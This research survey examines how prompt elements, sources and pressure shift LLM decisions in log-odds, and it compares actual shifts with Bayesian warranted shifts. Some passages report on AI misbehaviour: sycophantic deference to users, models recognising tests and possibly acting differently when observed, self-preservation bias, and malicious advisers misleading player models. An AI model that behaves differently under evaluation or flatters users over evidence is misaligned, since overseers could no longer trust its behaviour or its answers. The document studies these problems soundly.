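To test additivity, an experimenter measures the effects of two inputs separately and together, and checks whether the interaction is zero. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) extends this test to three prompt elements: output format, persona and degree of urgency. With three versions of each, a complete test has 27 conditions. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) codes each element as present or absent and adds regression terms for pairs and larger combinations.

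Whether two inputs interact depends on the unit. Suppose each input alone raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 70%, and both together raise it to 90%. In percentage points, the effects add exactly. In log-odds, each input alone produces a shift of 0.85 nats and both together produce a shift of 2.20, which is 0.50 more than the sum of the separate shifts, so the inputs interact. A report that two prompt elements interact is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale.

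In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) looked for interactions between individual adjectives. He drew 100 common adjectives at random and asked five models 285 multiple-choice questions, with different combinations of the adjectives in the instructions. He then estimated each adjective's Shapley value for accuracy. For the strongest adjectives, he kept one in every prompt and measured how the values of the others changed.

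Malmqvist reports that adjectives could amplify, weaken or reverse each other's effects in GPT-4o-mini, while the smaller phi-3 responded more literally. The evidence for this is thin, because the paper gives no table of interaction sizes and shows only a correlation across questions. In o3, "academic" tended to help on the questions where "active" and "plain" hurt. This doesn't establish an interaction, since two adjectives can have opposite effects on every question and still have a combined effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. The paper also measures effects on accuracy, so some interactions may arise only because accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

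*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for additivity, and it uses log-odds from the start. Boix-Adsera and Tessler placed irrelevant text before a two-way question, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. The text was a list of animals, some metadata, or a short story with varying paraphrases or typos. For each of 16 models and each pairing of text and question, they measured 12,000 random versions and fitted an equation with one weight for each fragment in each position and no interaction terms.

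On new prompts, the equation typically explained about 75% of the variation in log-odds, though the share ranged from roughly 30% to 99%. The researchers read the log-odds from the token scores, so the rest must come from interactions and errors in the estimated weights, not sampling noise.

Weak cues are an easy test of additivity, because almost any smooth response looks additive when each cue has a small effect. Prompts far outside the random range, where many cues push the same way, are a harder test, and the predictions often held there too. Stronger inputs of different kinds are less additive. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests, for example, a prompt and a vector together produced only 70% to 76% of the sum of their separate shifts.

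Some of that shortfall may come from averaging. Suppose two inputs each add exactly 2 nats on two questions, which have baselines of 1% and 20%. Calculated from the average probabilities, each input alone has a shift of 1.56 nats, but the two together have a shift of 2.73, less than the sum of 3.13. With baselines of 10% and 90%, the combined shift is instead larger than the sum, at 2.56 nats compared with 1.87. In both cases the inputs add perfectly on every question, so a test of additivity should also use shifts calculated question by question.

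Additivity is also more plausible for sentences than for words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) splits the log-odds of the correct answer into effects that appear only when every word in a set is present. Most of these effects were negligible and a few were large, as we would expect if "not" and "safe" matter mainly as a pair. Treating "not safe" as one element removes the interaction between the two words by definition.

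### How much is one document?

A steering strength of 2 is twice a strength of 1, but documents and arguments have no comparable unit. A study that compares one document with one argument only shows how those two texts differ, and a different pair could reverse the result. Dividing the effect by text length doesn't provide a natural unit either, since a second page that repeats the first may add nothing.

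The alternative is to sample many inputs of each kind and compare the distributions. Suppose 100 documents have a median shift of 0.3 nats and a 95th percentile of 2.5, while 100 arguments have a median of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 1.5. A typical argument is then stronger than a typical document, but an attacker who can choose the text would do better with a document. It is also useful to measure how often a random document moves the decision further than a random argument on the same question. This frequency has no unit, so the scale factor can't affect it.

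Effects are more uneven in some models and tasks than in others. In Malmqvist's study of 100 adjectives, the ten strongest accounted for 29% of the total effect in Llama-3-70B but 13% in phi-3. If all the adjectives had equal effects, any ten would account for 10%, so Malmqvist's description of a few "power words" in every model is an exaggeration for phi-3. In Llama-3-70B, the share fell to 14% on a second set of questions.

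The strongest adjectives also differed between models. Rankings correlated at 0.44 between o3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, and near zero for other pairs. By contrast, models largely agreed on the framing strategies of Geng and colleagues. For phi-3 and Llama-3-70B, the ranking on one set of questions was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on the other (0.002 and 0.019). Noise may explain part of this, because the second set had only 50 questions and noise weakens correlations even when the true rankings agree.

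Shifts are larger when inputs are selected for their strength. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose among paraphrases of a six-sentence story that has no bearing on the moral question after it. Qwen3-8B answered yes 6% of the time with the original wording and 99.93% of the time with the selected wording, a shift of 10 nats. The selected wording was the best that a large search could find, and a random paraphrase has far less effect.

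Comparing the strongest shifts found for different models or tasks is fair only if the searches were equally thorough, because trying more inputs tends to turn up larger shifts. If shifts follow a bell curve, the largest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 100 is 2.5 above, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.2 above. The input with the largest shift should also get a fresh set of runs, because its first result was probably due in part to luck.

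### Prompt format

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) predicted the score of a model's next token from the question and the template around it. In every model except two small GPT-2 models, the template explained far more of the variation than the question did. But a template that raises every token's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this result doesn't mean that templates matter more than questions for decisions.

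If a template adds the same number of nats to an option with and without an input, that addition also cancels when the input's shift is calculated. A template that changes the input's effect is a harder problem. When Malmqvist moved the instruction to be "sarcastic" from the start of the prompt to the end, its Shapley value for Llama-3-70B's accuracy went from −7 to −26 percentage points. When he asked models to act as an expert with the given quality, he counted nine reversals of direction among 25 combinations of model and adjective. The reversals in o3 are negligible because they involve effects of 0.2 points or less, but others are larger. Asking phi-3 to be "imaginative" lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points, while asking it to act as an imaginative expert raised it by 1.3.

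A comparison between two kinds of input should present each in several formats and report the spread of shifts as well as the average. If an argument produces a larger shift than a document in only half of the formats, its higher average is weak evidence that arguments move decisions more.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements come from experiments, but the people who need them want to know how models behave in real use. A model that can distinguish experiments from real use may respond to influence differently in each.

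Experiments differ in how artificial they look. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user had made a bet. The bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold in one version, or below it in the other. The bet is irrelevant to the number of spots, yet most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause. In a more realistic task, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble will pop when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the investment was in OpenAI. Effects like these therefore aren't confined to obviously artificial prompts, though a model may have recognised either task as a test.

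There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the best classifier ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time (chance is 50%). In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt described a real deployment still put the probability of being in an evaluation at 15% to 55%. Neither result shows how much suspecting a test changes a model's decisions. Telling a model that it is being tested wouldn't settle this, because the announcement is also a prompt edit and might work like a request to be careful.

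Reading a model's outputs is a poor way to check whether it recognizes a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) searched outputs for phrases such as "this is a test" and found them in under 1% of cases for most models, with three exceptions that included DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper, its measurements may understate the bias in deployment.

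When a model recognizes a test, the worst case for a common scale is that recognition weakens some inputs more than others, which could change their ranking. For example, a blatant appeal to authority may look like a test while a dull search result may not, and the experiment would then underrate the appeal. If recognition halved all of the model's shifts, the ratios between them would stay the same, as they do when the temperature changes. Researchers can check for uneven weakening by measuring each input in both artificial prompts and prompts taken from real use, and seeing whether the ratios hold.

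## Evidence, persuasion and pressure: how large a shift was justified

A log-odds shift gives the size of an influence, but it doesn't show whether the model was right to be influenced. A sound document and a flattering remark can each move a choice by 1 nat. Telling them apart takes a second number, the *warranted shift*, which is how far the evidence in the input should move someone who follows Bayes' rule. The difference is the *excess influence*:

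$$\text{excess influence} = \text{actual shift} - \text{warranted shift}.$$

Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time endorses one of two possible answers to a question. It would endorse that answer with probability 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so the warranted shift is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.386 nats. A model that starts at 50% should end at 80%. If it moves 3 nats, it ends at 95% and has over-updated by 1.6 nats. If it moves 0.5 nats, it ends at 62% and has under-updated by 0.9 nats.

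The same source deserves more weight when there are more options, because it is less likely to hit on any particular wrong answer by accident. With four options, a source that is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random warrants a shift of

$$\ln\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \ln\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 80% this is 2.48 nats. It is zero at 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below that.

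A source can also deserve less weight than its reliability suggests if it only passes on weak evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculates this effect for chips drawn from urns. Suppose 70% of the chips in one urn are red, and 30% in the other. Seeing a red chip drawn is worth ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats, in favour of the first urn. A report of a red chip from someone who is truthful 80% of the time is worth only 0.49 nats, because the probability of that report is 0.62 if the chip came from the first urn and 0.38 if it came from the second. Even if each urn held a single colour, the report would be worth at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

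### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared the four-option formula with what models do. They tested three small models that reason before answering, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After each question, they added a sentence saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thinks the answer is a certain option, chosen without regard to whether it was correct. They estimated the probabilities from 200 or 500 answers per condition.

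The professor had the largest effect, while the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog caused an average shift of at least 2 nats, all of it excess. The dog may have matched the friend because the models treated its guess as a joking version of the user's own. The average shift was about the same whether the option started at 10% or at 90%. This supports using log-odds as the unit, and it differs from the results of Kawada and Kellis, whose models gave their earlier preferences much less than full weight.

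The researchers then described the source in ways that should have changed its influence a lot:

| Prompt | Warranted shift (nats) | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source is right 95% of the time instead of 5% | +5.89 | +1.46 | +0.40 |
| Source is a malicious actor trying to mislead | Zero or negative | about +0.44 | about +0.44 |
| A professor says the answer is *not* this option | Negative | −3.1 | −1.5 |

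Stated accuracy had a quarter of the warranted effect in Qwen and 7% of it in Gemma. Both models still moved *towards* the endorsed option when the prompt gave the source an accuracy of 25%, or even 0%. They can move away from an option, as they did when a professor rejected it (last row), but they didn't treat a source's poor record as a reason for doubt. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) similarly found that models adjusted their confidence as Bayesian theory requires for true evidence but not for other kinds.

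When Guo and colleagues put the hints in a mock retrieved document, an explicit warning not to trust the document lowered the shifts by about 1 to 2 nats but left them well above zero.

Training may be responsible. If a developer rewards a model by $R$ for choosing the hinted answer and applies a penalty of weight $\beta$ for straying from its original behaviour, the optimal policy adds $R/\beta$ nats to the hinted answer's log-odds, whoever gave the hint. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model this way with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, for which the optimal shift is 1.67 nats, and it ended up following a source that carried no information. They had no access to the real models' training, so this is only a possible explanation. The real models also had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh sources better.

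### Sycophancy measured against the model's own probabilities

Nobody can state how accurate a source is on questions such as whether an action is moral, so in *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) calculate the justified shift from the model's own probabilities. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome, and for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. They then apply Bayes' rule to these three numbers and compare the result with the probability the model gives after seeing the evidence.

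Suppose a model assigns an outcome a probability of 40%, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome happens and 30% if it doesn't. The evidence is twice as likely if the outcome happens, so the warranted shift in log-odds is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which raises the outcome's probability to 57%. If the model's probability rises to 70% instead, it has shifted by 1.25 nats, which is 0.56 more than the evidence warranted.

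To measure sycophancy, they asked for the final probability in three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the evidence, the second added that a named person expects the outcome, and the third attributed this opinion to the user instead. The tasks were predicting how conversations end, judging the morality of actions, and judging what is acceptable in different countries.

| Model | Effect of another person's opinion (nats) | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's (nats) |
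|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The last column is a fair estimate of excess influence if the user knows no more than the other person. On that assumption, the excess was serious in the small Llama models and slight in the two closed models.

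The comparison with Bayes' rule was harder to interpret. Adding the user's opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's error by 0.097 (on a probability scale from 0 to 1) in cases where the model had already over-updated and the opinion pushed it further, but lowered the error by 0.104 where the model had under-updated. Averaged over all cases, the error hardly changed, which hides both effects. Atwell and colleagues don't count the decrease as better reasoning, since the opinion just happened to push in the right direction. Their Bayesian target also leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to assuming that the opinion carries no evidence.

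Consistency is a weak standard, because a model with absurd probabilities can still update them correctly. It is also awkward to train for. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, and the extra effect of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 nats. But the effect of another person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66 nats, so the model had partly replaced its deference to the user with deference to anyone's opinion.

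### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

A model can score well on a test of sycophancy by ignoring everyone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own when it came from the user and when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. Replacing the user with the credible source therefore raised the log-odds of adopting the answer by 0.3 nats for Opus and 2.6 for Sonnet, though these shifts are rough because they come from averages over questions. Sonnet gave users too much weight, but it distinguished much more sharply than Opus between good and bad support.

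Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy happens mostly because models treat a bare assertion as stronger evidence than it is. A model trying to please the user should agree less when the user won't see its answer, but telling four frontier models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference. In two small open models, the researchers also zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

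Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect, so a test should report the excess for several levels of support. A model that shifts by 1 nat for every source has an excess of 1 nat for a worthless source and −1.2 nats for a source that justifies a shift of 2.2. Reporting only the first number would reward developers for making the model ignore both sources.

### Arguments over several turns

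The warranted shift is easy to get wrong when a claim is repeated. Three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, together warrant a shift of 4.16 nats on a two-option question. A single user who is right 80% of the time and says the same thing three times still warrants only 1.386. If a model is 95% sure of its answer and the three sources disagree, its confidence should fall to 23%, but if the single user disagrees three times, it should fall only to 83%. Judging the persuasion experiments of Tan and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave up half of its correct answers after three messages, therefore requires knowing how much new evidence each message contained, not just how many messages there were.

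New facts may deserve little weight too, if the speaker chose them to fit a conclusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this misleads people whose chatbots offer evidence selected to match their beliefs. A model given evidence by an advocate has the same problem. Suppose a study supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One favourable study picked at random then provides 1.386 nats of evidence for the claim. An advocate with five such independent studies will almost always have a favourable one to present if the claim is true, but will also have one 67% of the time if it is false. The study the advocate presents therefore provides only 0.40 nats, although the model reads the same text in both cases.

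Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview give much more weight to advice that contradicts them than to advice that agrees. Under Bayes' rule, an adviser of a given reliability should shift the log-odds by the same number of nats in either case. The models also became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them less willing to change it. The same challenge can therefore move a model too far or hardly at all, depending on which tendency is stronger.

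### Good and bad advice in a puzzle game

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion over many turns in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. One careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Five models from 2025 took turns as player and adviser on ten puzzles, and the player had twice as many moves as the shortest solution needs. The adviser received that solution from a planning program, so its skill mattered less, and it could step in whenever the player left its recommended path. Some advisers had instructions to help and others to make the player fail. In a third condition, the adviser was also malicious, but the player was warned that it might be.

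*Persuasion* is the share of games in which the adviser changed the outcome in the direction it wanted, leaving out games where the player would have reached that outcome alone. *Vigilance* measures how well the player handles the advice. The player gains a point for resisting bad advice or profiting from good advice and loses one for doing the opposite, and the total is divided by the number of games that count. The score runs from −1 to 1.

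| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Persuasion | Vigilance | Vigilance when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.06 |

Players solved 88% of the puzzles with a helpful adviser and 37% with a malicious one. Grok 4 Fast solved nearly every puzzle alone but was the easiest to mislead. Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at the task, persuasion and vigilance are separable abilities. In their regressions, skill was not significantly linked to either of the other two.

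The case for separating persuasion from vigilance is weaker. The two rankings in the table are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87, although five models are too few to establish a link. Grok and Claude swap places at the bottom, and Claude scored low on persuasion because it sometimes gave the correct plan when it was told to mislead.

GPT-5's vigilance score also needs careful interpretation. The measure is meant to reward models for telling good advice from bad, much as the selective models of Li and colleagues do. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone, so no game could show whether it benefits from good advice, and it would have scored a perfect 1 even if it had ignored every message.

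The score measures the result, but how far a player should have shifted depends on what it had reason to believe. A weak player that doesn't know the adviser is malicious may be right to follow its advice. The warned condition is therefore a better test. In that condition, Gemini improved greatly, while DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed.

### When nobody knows the warranted shift

The obvious objection to measuring excess influence is that the warranted shift is clear only in artificial tasks. Shapira and colleagues decline to give a general rule for how much a model should revise its answers, because the right weight for a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the model's role and the stakes.

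Experimenters can avoid much of the difficulty by using tasks with one correct answer and inputs that contain no evidence about it. The warranted shift is then zero, and the whole effect is excess. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used irrelevant product reviews in a task where the shopper's requirements alone determined the right product. Professional rules can sometimes establish that the warranted shift is zero. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) points out that auditing standards imply that a challenge without evidence should not change an auditor's judgment. But the standards also treat a partner's review comment as a legitimate input, so even in auditing it is not always clear that the warranted shift is zero.

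When the input contains evidence, knowing the correct answer isn't enough to judge how large a shift was justified. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) collected 972,000 responses from nine models that had read claims about what experts or the majority believe. It tests whether models change their answers more often when the claim points to the benchmark's answer than when it points away, and reports "directional blindness" in moral judgment. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that authority labels can pull models towards an answer whether or not it is correct. Bayes' rule requires some of this behaviour. A source that is right 80% of the time should shift the log-odds by 1.386 nats towards its claim whether or not the claim is correct, because the listener can't tell which case applies. The model's own knowledge of the question is already in its starting log-odds. An equal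 shift in both directions is a fault only if the source deserved no weight, or if its message gave the model a way to check the claim.

Another objection is that a source's reliability is a guess. For a single claim, it is enough to average the possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If a user is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or someone guessing at random between two options, the average is 70%, which warrants a shift of 0.85 nats. When even the average is uncertain, a range can still show that some shifts are excessive. A reliability between 60% and 90% warrants a shift between 0.41 and 2.20 nats, so a shift of 3 is too large by at least 0.8, while a shift of 1 could be too large or too small.

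The shift a source justifies also depends on which wrong answers it tends to choose. The four-option formula assumes that errors fall evenly on the wrong answers. If a source that is right 80% of the time always errs by choosing the most tempting wrong answer, its endorsement of that answer justifies a shift of 1.386 nats instead of 2.48. Shapira and colleagues had their sources endorse the wrong option that another model found most plausible, so the formula could overstate the shift those endorsements justified.

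An experimenter can check whether evidence moves a model more than pressure does without estimating reliability. *BeliefScope* (2026) measures the two effects separately and subtracts the effect of pressure from that of evidence. Reporting only the difference can mislead. In one comparison, the difference for Llama was positive mainly because the model moved against the pressure, while the evidence had almost no effect on average.

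### Instructions and steering vectors

The likelihood ratio is a poor measure of how far an instruction should move a decision. "Choose the cheaper hotel" contains no evidence that the cheaper hotel is better, but an assistant should obey it because the choice belongs to the user. The ratio does apply when an instruction is meant to settle a matter of fact. For example, an order to say that a bridge is safe warrants no change in the probability that it is safe.

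A steering vector contains no statement, so its warranted shift on a factual question is zero and its excess influence is its entire effect. A more informative test is whether the vector brings the model's responses to other inputs closer to the shifts those inputs warrant. Suppose a vector meant to reduce sycophancy lowers the effect of a worthless opinion from 2 nats to 0.5, and the effect of an expert opinion that warrants 2.2 nats from 2.4 to 0.8. The error on the worthless opinion falls by 1.5 nats, but the error on the expert opinion grows from 0.2 to 1.4. Shapira and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off when they steered two open models against sycophancy, as the models also became less willing to follow credible sources.
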